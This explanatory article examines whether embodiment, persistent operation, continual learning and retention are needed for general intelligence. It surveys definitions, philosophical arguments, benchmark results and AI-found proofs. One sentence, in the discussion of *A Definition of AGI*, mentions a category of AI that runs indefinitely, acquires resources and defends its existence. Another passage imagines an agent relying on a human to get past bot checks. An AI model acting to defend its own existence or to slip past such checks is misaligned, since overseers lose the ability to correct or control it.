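# Embodiment, persistent operation and continual learning: are they necessary for intelligence, and how hard are they to add to AI systems?

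## The properties in question and what today's AI systems have of them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do many kinds of task about as well as a capable person. People disagree about whether such systems already exist, and much of the disagreement concerns four properties that humans have and AI systems have only partly or not at all: embodiment, persistent operation, continual learning and retention. Most of the AI systems in question are language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text (often images and sound as well) and then train further to do tasks. Sceptics point out that a language model has no body, stops between requests, does not learn once it is in use, and keeps little of what it picks up. Some of them conclude that it cannot be generally intelligent. Other people regard these gaps as engineering problems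 or as irrelevant.

### The four properties

Embodiment means having a body with sensors and movement through which a system acts on the physical world. On a minimal reading, a camera and a gripper controlled by a program are enough, so a warehouse robot qualifies. A demanding reading requires a living body that has to keep itself alive. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theoretical paper on agency, bases a measure of biological intelligence on something close to the demanding reading. The measure multiplies a system's average viability, roughly how well it maintains the conditions of its own existence, by the competence it gains per unit of data, energy, development and time. A system with zero viability therefore scores zero however fast it learns. Arguments about embodiment often concern grounding, the link between symbols or internal states and the things outside the system that they are about.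 For example, a child connects the word "hot" with stoves, but it is unclear what a network trained on text connects the word with.

A system operates persistently if it runs on its own continuing schedule and carries state forward, instead of running only when prompted. In the minimal sense, a program that a timer starts every hour qualifies if it can read the notes it saved in earlier runs. In the strict sense, the process must never stop, just as a brain stays active during sleep.

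Continual learning means improving from experience throughout use, after initial training. At a minimum, it includes any way of using earlier work to improve later work, even keeping a page of notes. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject, sets a much higher standard in *Teaching AI to learn*, an early-2026 article from the AI news site Transformer. Liu thinks a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from whatever happens to it, work out what problem it is facing, and absorb new material without overwriting the old.

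Retention means keeping what one has learned, and using it, over months or years. It differs from continual learning, and a system can have either without the other. A person with severe amnesia may get better at a puzzle over an afternoon and have no memory of it the next day, while a hard disk stores data without getting better at anything. In the minimal sense, a system retains a fact if it can look the fact up later. In the more demanding sense, what the system has learned must shape its behaviour without a reminder, alongside everything else it has learned. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of the more demanding sense, which checks whether a system keeps applying a user's preferences or corrections "consistently and unprompted over time".

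### How a language model is trained and run

A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, the weights hold the grammar, facts and habits of reasoning that helped with the predictions. Developers then train the network further on tasks and on people's judgments of its answers.

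After training a model, developers deploy it, which means putting the finished weights on servers where users can reach them. The weights normally stay fixed after that. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them, as Transformer points out. Developers keep the weights fixed because a model that updated itself on every comment would be easy for malicious users to corrupt, and because new training tends to erase old abilities, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

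The context window, which is the text and other input that a model can take into account at one time, does change from one request to the next. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* likens it to working memory. An application sends the model a request containing the standing instructions, any documents, and the user's message. The model produces an answer token by token, and the answer also takes up room in the window. When the user writes again, the application resends the whole conversation with the new message at the end. A chat that feels continuous is therefore a series of separate runs over a growing transcript, and there is no further run if the user never replies.

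The context window of Anthropic's current models holds up to a million tokens, about a dozen novels by Transformer's rule of thumb. Accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, which Anthropic calls "context rot". When a long conversation nears the limit, software can replace its earlier parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Models can do better at a task by using examples, corrections or results in the window. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

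Information that must outlast the context window has to be stored outside the model. External memory consists of files, notes or databases that a system writes and later reads back into its context window. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes one version, using an example in which a model is asked to help with a customer's complaint. The model first outputs a request to list its memory directory. The application carries out the request and returns the names of two files, one with customer service guidelines and one with refund policies. The model requests the guidelines, the application puts their text into the context window, and the model uses them to draft its reply. The model never accesses the storage directly. Software also adds a standing instruction to assume interruption, because the context window might be reset at any moment and any unrecorded progress would be lost.

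Agents, systems that repeatedly act and observe the results, rely heavily on this arrangement. Every session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts with an empty context window, according to the company's *How Claude remembers your project*. Knowledge is carried between sessions in two kinds of file: instructions that people write, and notes that the model writes for itself after corrections. The publication Transformer compares a chatbot with stored notes to Leonard, the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin.

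### What deployed systems have in late 2026

The answer depends on the reading, and for most of the properties it also depends on what developers have put around the model.

| Property | Minimal reading | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Absent from most language models; present where a vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into robot movements | Absent |
| Persistent operation | Present where developers add a schedule and memory files | Absent: the model computes only while it handles a request |
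| Continual learning | Present, through the context window and written notes | Absent: weights normally stay fixed, and developers choose what goes into any retraining |
| Retention | Present, through external memory | Partial: notes last indefinitely, but affect behaviour only when they re-enter the window |

Most deployed models keep the same weights until the next release. A few developers retrain a deployed model on records of its use and replace it with the updated version, sometimes within hours.

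The entry for continual learning has changed fastest, and a test called ARC-AGI-3 gives an idea of how far. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial what the goal is and how the game works. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the test, and by November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores between 97% and 100%.

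GPT-6 Astra's score also depended on what was preserved from one move to the next. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, tried the model in two set-ups. In the first, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the second, the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% in the first set-up and 98.6% in the second, with the same weights and effort setting. The best result, 99.9%, came at a lower effort setting. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in a set-up that discarded its reasoning after every action, and that OpenAI objected that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up as well as the model. So a model with frozen weights can learn a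 new game well, but it loses information when it has to rely on its own notes instead of its preserved reasoning. The games are short and have fixed rules, so these results are weak evidence about learning over months.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

The claim that intelligence needs a body, or continual learning, may mean that the property is part of what intelligence is, that intelligence cannot develop without it, or that a system without it is of little practical use. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

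Walking means moving on foot, so a person who crosses town in a wheelchair has not walked, even though they have crossed town. If having a body were part of what intelligence means in the same way, a system without a body would lack intelligence by definition, but it might still do everything for which people value intelligence. An employer or a regulator would then learn very little from the true statement that the system lacked intelligence.

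A human being needs a childhood to become a competent adult, but it does not follow that adults must remain children in order to reason, or that childhood is part of reasoning. Similarly, even if infants have to handle objects before they can form concepts, this does not show that an adult who can no longer move has lost those concepts, or that there is no other way to acquire them.

A property can be indispensable for a kind of work without being part of the worker's intelligence. Suppose someone starts a new job and each night forgets everything about it. By the second month colleagues would reasonably find this person exhausting, since, as Transformer notes, the capacity to learn bit by bit is a large part of what makes human workers valuable. But on the first morning the newcomer was no less intelligent than any other new employee. The job also requires a password and perhaps a work permit,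 and neither has anything to do with intelligence.

Sorting real claims into these categories is harder than sorting the examples, because humans are the only agreed case of general intelligence. It is therefore not obvious which human traits any general intelligence must share and which are accidents of our history. To address this, Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, keeps a property only if its absence would stop a system from meeting a working definition of general intelligence in some non-trivial class of domains. That definition is the capacity to acquire and deploy competencies in any domain, given enough time and information. The test is sensible, but its results depend heavily on the definition. Some form of learning qualifies automatically because the definition includes the word "acquire", while a body qualifies only if some class of tasks is impossible for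 any system without one.

### Competence, learning efficiency and the human profile

The simplest definition equates general intelligence with competence, meaning how many kinds of task a system can do and how well. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, develops a version of this definition based on ten faculties, including perception, reasoning, learning and memory. Evaluators would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then measure the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The framework deliberately assesses what a system accomplishes regardless of how it does so. It covers the whole system with its built-in tools, so a model that consults a file counts as remembering. Burnell and colleagues admit the awkward consequence that a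 model's measured intelligence varies with the software around it.

Competence definitions require a body, a continuous process or changing weights only if a task on their list does. For example, fixing a sink requires some kind of body, and running a project for a year requires some way to retain information. Burnell and colleagues include motor movements, along with speech and text, in one of their faculties, the production of outputs.

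François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher who later helped to found ARC Prize, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills over some range of tasks. Tasks that differ from the practice material count for more. Chollet rejects competence as the measure because enough training data or built-in knowledge can produce skill at a known task, so that skill shows little about the system that has it.

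Chollet makes the last part precise with a quantity called generalization difficulty:

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

Here S is the shortest program that performs well enough on the real test, and T is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly on the practice material. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | T) is that length when T is given. The difficulty is near 0 if T also passes the test, and near 1 if knowing T hardly helps to describe S. Memorising the practice material is therefore of almost no use on a difficult task.

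The formal model separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it generates. During training, the intelligent system produces a skill program, receives feedback and updates itself. Evaluation involves only a fixed skill program. In Chollet's example of a neural network that plays games, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is only a skill program. On a strict reading, a deployed language model is likewise a product of intelligence but is not itself intelligent.

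A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game inside its context window is acquiring a skill, even if its weights don't change. Chollet separates the intelligent system from the skill programs it generates, but he describes this split as a conceptual device, allows a skill program to have working memory, and adds that in real life the whole system keeps adapting during a test. ARC Prize accordingly tests deployed models, and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. ARC Prize still does not call it AGI, because the games are far more closed than the real world.

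Chollet's definition includes learning, but not embodiment or persistent operation. Inputs and outputs are strings of bits, which may or may not come from a robot's sensors and go to its motors. For simplicity, the basic model also wipes the system's state between tasks, although Chollet says that one can extend it to lifelong learning. One problem with identifying intelligence with learning is that a system that has stopped learning would count as having no intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), a paper on the physics of intelligence, separates the useful structure that a system has from the rate at which it gains more. On this account, a deployed system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but "not zero intelligence".

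Hendrycks and colleagues take a third approach and define AGI as matching the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. They derive ten abilities, worth 10% each, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both scored 0% on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. The questions testing this ability are about everyday things, such as the name of a person met yesterday, the ending of a user's draft novel, or the items on a grocery list.

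Those figures are old. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no later model, and Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects the later GPT-5.4 to do better when it runs as an agent, especially on memory. The zero also depends on what Hendrycks and colleagues count as memory. They class very long context windows and document search as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing ability, and suggest that a real memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the weights. A LessWrong post, *a bad definition of agi*, objects that they guaranteed the result by turning off external tools for the memory test. Hendrycks and colleagues give a factual argument for not counting the workarounds, which is that long contexts need a lot of computation, overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that build up over days or weeks. If note-taking systems came to manage such tasks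 well, that argument would no longer hold, and the exclusion would rest only on a preference about mechanism.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that the scoring gives storage too little weight. Because all abilities are weighted equally, a system with no storage loses only ten points out of a hundred, and Reynolds doubts that anything that retains nothing between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

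On embodiment, *A Definition of AGI* makes the opposite choice and leaves out motor skills and touch, to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The underlying theory did not require this. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen broad human abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, that includes tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities. Persistent operation is also missing from the definition's ten abilities. It puts an AI that can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence in a separate category, "Self-Sustaining AI", which it says might arrive before or after AGI.

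### How a definition can settle the question in advance

Researchers could agree about a system's abilities and still judge it differently. Suppose a system could master any new desk job in an afternoon, faster than a person would, but forgot it all by morning. It would be highly intelligent on Chollet's basic definition, which doesn't require anything to survive from one task to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues could give it at most 90%, so they would not count it as AGI. If the system were given a notebook, the evaluators at Google DeepMind might well pass it on memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues would regard the notebook as one more contortion.

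Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared how different definitions of AGI bear on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim was supported under a performance-based definition, but not under definitions based on skill acquisition or a human psychometric profile. It could not be judged under an economic definition without data on how much labour the systems had replaced. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the details deserve some caution.

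Some of those verdicts can also change as AI systems improve, even if the definition stays the same. Aguilera Briones cites a score of 24% for the best competition entry of 2025 on one of Chollet's benchmarks, and the leading models of November 2026 score above 90% on all three generations of the series. Such progress could not change a verdict that depends on a rule about what counts, such as a rule that notes are not memory or that touch is not part of the mind.

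## The view that intelligence needs none of them

Some people judge intelligence purely by what a system can do, so they think a body, persistent operation or continual learning matters only where it changes that. Many of them trace the idea to the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) asked whether machines can think. Turing found that question too vague and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought it would be as unreasonable to mark a machine down for its looks as to mark a person down for losing a race against an aeroplane. Typing hides voice, appearance and strength, so the game separates people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones.

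Turing excluded the body from the test, but not from the possible ways to build a machine that passes it. The paper ends by proposing to build a simple "child machine" and educate it, either through abstract activities such as chess or by giving it good sense organs and teaching it English as people teach a child. Turing recommended trying both. The paper hardly uses the word "intelligence", as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. It is therefore a better source for the method of judging by behaviour than for a definition of general intelligence.

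### The argument from performance

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) apply Turing's method to language models and conclude that the models already have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They require both breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those fields). They do not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either, or a human-like design, since the brain is only one way to build a mind.

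Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation. We hear other people talk, watch them solve problems, and conclude that they are intelligent because nothing else explains their behaviour as well. We do this without looking inside their heads to check that they understand. No single observation proves that they are intelligent, but the evidence builds up. Chen and colleagues think fairness requires judging machines the same way.

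Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Turing's game tests. In a March 2025 trial, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The second level is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, together with competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues argued that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence cannot require the third because very few people reach it.

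Chen and colleagues answer the objection about bodies with three cases, which Daily Nous quotes. People would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it conversed with us by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The third case is a real person, the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. They conclude that movement is separable from general intelligence, and that critics who demand a body apply a standard they would apply only to AI.

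Hawking is good evidence that an adult can lose nearly all movement and remain a great physicist. But he could still see, hear and feel, and he had grown up with a working body, so his case doesn't show that intelligence can develop without a body, and it is little evidence about whether intelligence needs senses. The alien and the brain in a vat would apply more broadly, but they are imaginary, and people who readily call them intelligent may only be relying on assumptions about how such beings came to exist.

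On autonomy, Chen and colleagues grant that language models do not form independent goals, and that even agents typically act only when a user sets a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as answering accurately but only when asked, and conclude that models "need not initiate goals to count as intelligent". The comparison also counts against requiring persistent operation, because an oracle can be silent between questions. It works well for short questions, but in a year-long project someone has to notice when the plan has gone wrong, and a system that waits for a question will not.

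On learning, Chen and colleagues answer the objection that a language model needs vast amounts of text to pick up a concept that children learn from a few examples. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. Anyone who agrees with Chollet that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills will say that the faster learner is more intelligent, even though the two play equally well. The example also compares people who have finished learning, so it doesn't address whether a system must be able to go on learning. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, comes closer to that question by comparing language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe trouble forming new memories. He doubts that this deficit makes a person less generally intelligent.

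### Replies to Chen and colleagues

Several of the objections concern consistency. Daniel Story, also writing at Daily Nous, notes that the commentary defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then calls it an anthropocentric bias to include tasks that involve movement. If motor control is a core human cognitive ability, a disembodied alien could be intelligent and still lack general intelligence under that definition. Chen and colleagues could reply that motor control isn't cognitive, or that the definition only requires "almost all cognitive tasks". Either way, their definition would decide whether general intelligence requires a body, and the Hawking example would add nothing to the argument.

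Will Conner, who disclaims expertise, thinks the commentary misses why people care about bodies. He says they believe general intelligence requires a system to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which every known intelligent creature does through a body. Few of them, in his view, believe that flesh itself is special. He adds that such a system would have to form new goals when it meets a new situation. His point about feedback is a fair criticism of the commentary's argument, but it supports the commentary's conclusion, because a program can get feedback from a compiler, a game or a website. If feedback is what matters, intelligence requires interaction, and a body is one way to provide it.

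The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a more serious difficulty with the inference itself. A machine that only looked up replies in a table covering every possible typed conversation would pass Turing's test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but the example still shows that good output does not guarantee intelligence. Maudlin then argues that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available evidence, including evidence about where the behaviour came from. A glance is enough to identify an apple in a grocery store, unless you know that many people have been working hard to make things that look like apples. Similarly, a good essay is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a machine built to produce good essays than when it comes from an unassisted student.

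Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, raises the same worry more strongly. Salvaggio argues that because engineers optimise language models to produce text that resembles the work of a thinking person, it is circular to treat the resemblance as a sign of thought. Salvaggio makes an exception for tasks with a test outside language, such as coding, where the code either runs or doesn't. A machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell apart from one that can.

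*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a longer version of a reply published in Nature. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, and that the difference shows up when conditions change. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including photographs they have not seen before, but it does not follow that they reason flexibly about people. In one comparison, humans and language models often agreed on how reliable news sources were. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models stayed confident. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also hold that AGI originally meant robust competence in new environments together with autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, and they count the lack of persistent goals against current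 models.

The evidence on news sources concerns reliability, which a body or a continuous process would not obviously improve. Maudlin's argument does not establish a need for a body either. Maudlin would find the inference much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved rather than been built by a large engineering team. So these replies weaken the positive case that language models are intelligent more than they support the claim that intelligence requires any of the four properties. *Turing cycles* (2026), a post on the philosopher P.D. Magnus's blog, suggests that the debate is so hard to settle because human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, and AI may have it in one sense but not in another. If so, the need for a body may also vary by ability, and may differ between mathematics and plumbing.

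### Chalmers's argument for thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) defends a narrower claim that does not depend on how well any current system performs. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, he argues against the thesis that a being can think only if it can sense or once could. The thesis matters for AI because of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a system come to mean anything. If symbols can get meaning only through the senses, and language models have no senses, then language models do not think.

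Chalmers's counterexample is a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses and has no mental imagery either. Bodily senses count as senses here, so the being has never felt its own limbs or heartbeat. The argument runs as follows:

1. We can conceive of a pure thinker without any evident contradiction.
2. If we can conceive of something in this way, it is possible, unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason to distrust the conception or the step from conceivable to possible.
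3. There is no good defeater in the case of pure thinkers.
4. Therefore pure thinkers are possible, and thinking does not require senses.

To support the first premise, Chalmers imagines an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. He keeps the example small because a single case of thought without senses would refute the claim that all thought requires them.

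The second premise allows for exceptions because people can seem to conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. Someone who knew no chemistry might imagine water without hydrogen, but water is H2O, so they would at best be imagining another liquid that resembles water. Thinking might likewise have a hidden nature that involves the senses, in which case the imagined system would only be doing something similar, which Chalmers calls "schminking". Chalmers doubts that our concept of thinking is so closely tied to humans, and adds that AI systems that schmink would in any case be on a par with humans who think.

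Chalmers spends most of his argument on the third premise. Several theories in philosophy and psychology connect thought with the senses, the body or the environment, and he distinguishes a weak version of each, which applies to some thinking, from a strong version, which applies to all of it. For example, it is plausible that the concept of red consists partly of sensory representation, but much less plausible that the concept of two does. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have argued, however, that even abstract concepts have a sensory basis in humans. Thinking about water may require some connection to actual water, but it is hard to see what connection "two plus two is four" would require. Chalmers treats theories that place thought partly in the body, in movement or in external tools in the same way. The weak versions are compatible with a pure thinker.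 Only the strong versions would be defeaters, and Chalmers finds little support for them.

Premise three is a claim about the current evidence, and Chalmers describes the whole case as an overview that falls short of a decisive argument. The first premise can also be challenged. Someone who regards thinking as an activity of living bodies will say that the imagined arithmetic system manipulates symbols and that we have merely called this thinking. That opponent and Chalmers could still agree on everything the system does, so their disagreement would matter much less for what the system could achieve than for whether it has a mind. Chalmers does imagine pure thinkers as conscious, but the argument does not need this.

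Even if the argument succeeds, pure thinkers would be limited. They could have logical, mathematical and causal concepts and the concept of a self, and they could form hypotheses about an outside world made up of quantities related by laws. But they could not fully grasp concepts such as red, painful or loud, or understand from the inside what it is to walk or dance. Their conception of space would be mathematical at best. They could not think "that one" about an object in front of them, and arguably could not think about Barack Obama or water at all, because nothing would connect them to either.

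Language would remove some of these limits. Chalmers imagines a "thinker/talker", which has no senses beyond a channel for receiving and sending text. It could learn from testimony, and it could think about Obama as most people do, by picking up his name from others whose use of it traces back to him. It would still have only a second-hand grasp of red. Language models are more like the thinker/talker than the pure thinker, and if they think at all, Chalmers expects them to share the thinker/talker's limits. On a broad definition, their text input counts as a sense, in which case it is wrong to object that they have no senses.

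None of this implies that a human could develop this way. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a person born with no working senses would never come to think. The senses could therefore be necessary for human thought to develop without being necessary for all possible thinkers.

### Grounding and learning, but no body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reject one of the four properties and keep at least one other. They count a system as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict signals, understands causes and learns from experience. They then ask what each of these requires:

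| Component | Needs grounding? | Needs a body? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes | No | Something outside the symbols has to make some states better than others |
| Prediction | No | No | Language models predict text from its statistics |
| Understanding of causes | Yes | No | The system must act and observe results, but it can do so in a digital environment |
| Learning from experience | Yes | No | Programs learn by trial and error in games and simulations |

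Their example is a language model that browses the internet, saves files as memory and writes its own tools. Its task is to earn a certain sum of money by a deadline. It could sell code fixes or data processing, measure which work pays best, and do more of that. A cooperative human transfers money and passes checks that block bots, but contributes no ideas. The agent needs no body of its own, though it relies on the human's legal identity and occasionally on the human to do physical tasks.

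In this account, a system learns from experience when past events lead it to change its "internal or external states" in pursuit of a goal. It can therefore learn by writing notes, without changing its weights. An agent must also interact continuously with its environment, which comes close to requiring persistent operation while a task lasts. So Ma and Narayanan agree with Chen and colleagues only on whether intelligence needs a body.

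Their definition may assume the conclusion. They derived its four components from five older definitions, including Chollet's and that of the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. None of the five mentions a body, and neither do the four components drawn from them. But someone could accept those components and still insist that only physical action teaches a system about causes, and the record of programs that learn in simulated environments is evidence against that view.

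The argument has much less force against someone who thinks that intelligence belongs to living things that must keep themselves alive, because that person denies that the four components are enough. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just one difficult, long-lasting goal, and that a sufficiently complex digital goal could replace it. That may be right, but it restates the view that only function matters, which is the point in dispute.

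The other half of their conclusion, that grounding is necessary, has a logical gap. They argue that any system with all four components is intelligent, but to show that grounding is necessary they would have to show that nothing can be intelligent without a component that depends on grounding. Their only support for this is the observation that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions. Their notion of grounding is also very broad. They leave open whether training on text alone can provide it, and if it can, the requirement excludes almost no existing language models.

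Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, a feel for how objects move and respond, and they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems. But they do not regard physical intuition as part of intelligence, because a system in a digital environment can master that environment without it. This argument is less convincing for general intelligence, since many human tasks involve physical objects. Their expectation that embodied systems would come first has also held up poorly in at least one field, mathematics, where systems without bodies have now reached the forefront of research.

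### What systems without bodies have proved

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal version of its model Claude. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary space to infinitely many dimensions while keeping lengths and angles. A bounded linear operator is a rule that moves every point of such a space in a regular way and stretches nothing by more than a fixed factor. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every such operator keeps the points of some smaller part of the space within that part. The part must be a closed subspace, roughly an infinite-dimensional counterpart of a line or plane through the origin, and cannot be the origin alone or the whole space. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no such subspace, but only in more general spaces without angles, so the question stayed open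 for Hilbert spaces.

Claude answered no to the invariant subspace problem in a five-page paper, Antipov reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). It constructed an operator from stacked blocks of small shifts that leaves no smaller closed subspace intact. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. In an independent rebuild described in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), three separate checking programs accepted the proof, and the formal statement matched the original question. The result contradicts two 2023 preprints, one by Enflo, that claimed the answer was yes.

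OpenAI's result from 24 November 2026 concerns how much work it takes to multiply square matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for two n-by-n grids takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. The exponent cannot be lower than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many expected 2 to be the true value. OpenAI's paper proves that the true value is exactly 9/4. With the best possible methods, doubling n for very large grids multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method.

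OpenAI published the first half of the proof, the faster method, in October, and several mathematicians soon proved it again in their own ways, according to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka also wrote up the method with an explicit algorithm, in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). The second half, in the November paper, shows that no method can do better. If some algorithm beat 9/4, it could be used to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would end up smaller than a separate theorem allows, which is a contradiction. The Lean proof covers the value of the exponent for algorithms that add, subtract and multiply.

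These results help answer Maudlin's and Salvaggio's worries. A look-up table can return only what someone has put into it, and nobody had these answers to put in. Fluent prose has no effect on a proof checker, so the proofs pass the kind of external test that Salvaggio accepts for code. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had discounted AI proofs of some lesser open problems as fast recombination of known techniques, but they wrote before the results of autumn 2026. Recombination does describe some of the AI work, as it does much of what human mathematicians do. Anthropic says that an earlier result of Claude's, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, "draws heavily" on existing papers, and that the advance came from combining them.

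The results show that a system does not need a body to do original mathematics of the highest difficulty. This refutes any theory that abstract reasoning requires a body at the time of reasoning, unless its defenders say that the systems produce proofs without reasoning. The results are much less informative about persistent operation and continual learning. A long search for a proof involves keeping track of failed attempts and building on partial successes, so it may depend on learning and memory within the task.

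Mathematics is also the most favourable field for a system without senses. Chalmers expected a pure thinker to do best there, and mathematical concepts depend least on colour, touch or movement. Success in mathematics is weak evidence of ability in fields such as cooking or nursing. Showing that a system meets a definition of intelligence that requires breadth would take evidence from many such fields.

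The systems also learned from records that embodied people made. A neuroscientist interviewed by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a research institute in London, says that large models excel "because they were literally trained on us". Chalmers concedes that although language models do well on questions about colours and directions, their training text is full of descriptions by people who could see and move, so "an indirect sort of sensory grounding" is still at work. Intelligence may still need a body somewhere in its history, even if that body is not the system's own.

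Human mathematicians inherit most of what they know too. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) links human achievement to large communities of knowledge that language, and especially writing, made possible. No one concludes that a mathematician who learned algebra from books is less intelligent than the people who invented it. Unlike language models, however, humanity as a whole began without any books.

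A system that learned without human records would be a clearer test. Ma and Narayanan cite a Google DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players after learning entirely from games against itself. It shows that at least one demanding intellectual skill can develop without a body or examples of human play. But Go is a single game, and people wrote down its rules for the program, so this is weak evidence that a broad intelligence could develop in the same way.

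## The view that intelligence needs a body

People who think intelligence needs a body give at least four reasons, and they mean different things by "body". Some would accept a machine with a camera and a gripper, while others would reject any machine that is not alive.

### Symbols defined only by other symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a purely symbolic AI program to a person with no first language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more unknown words, so the person would never get started. Someone who already spoke English might eventually work out the meanings, much as code-breakers decipher ancient languages by relying on their first language and their experience of the world. A purely symbolic program manipulates symbols by rules that depend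 only on their shapes, so Harnad thought the symbols had meaning only for the people who use the program, just as the words in a book have meaning only for its readers.

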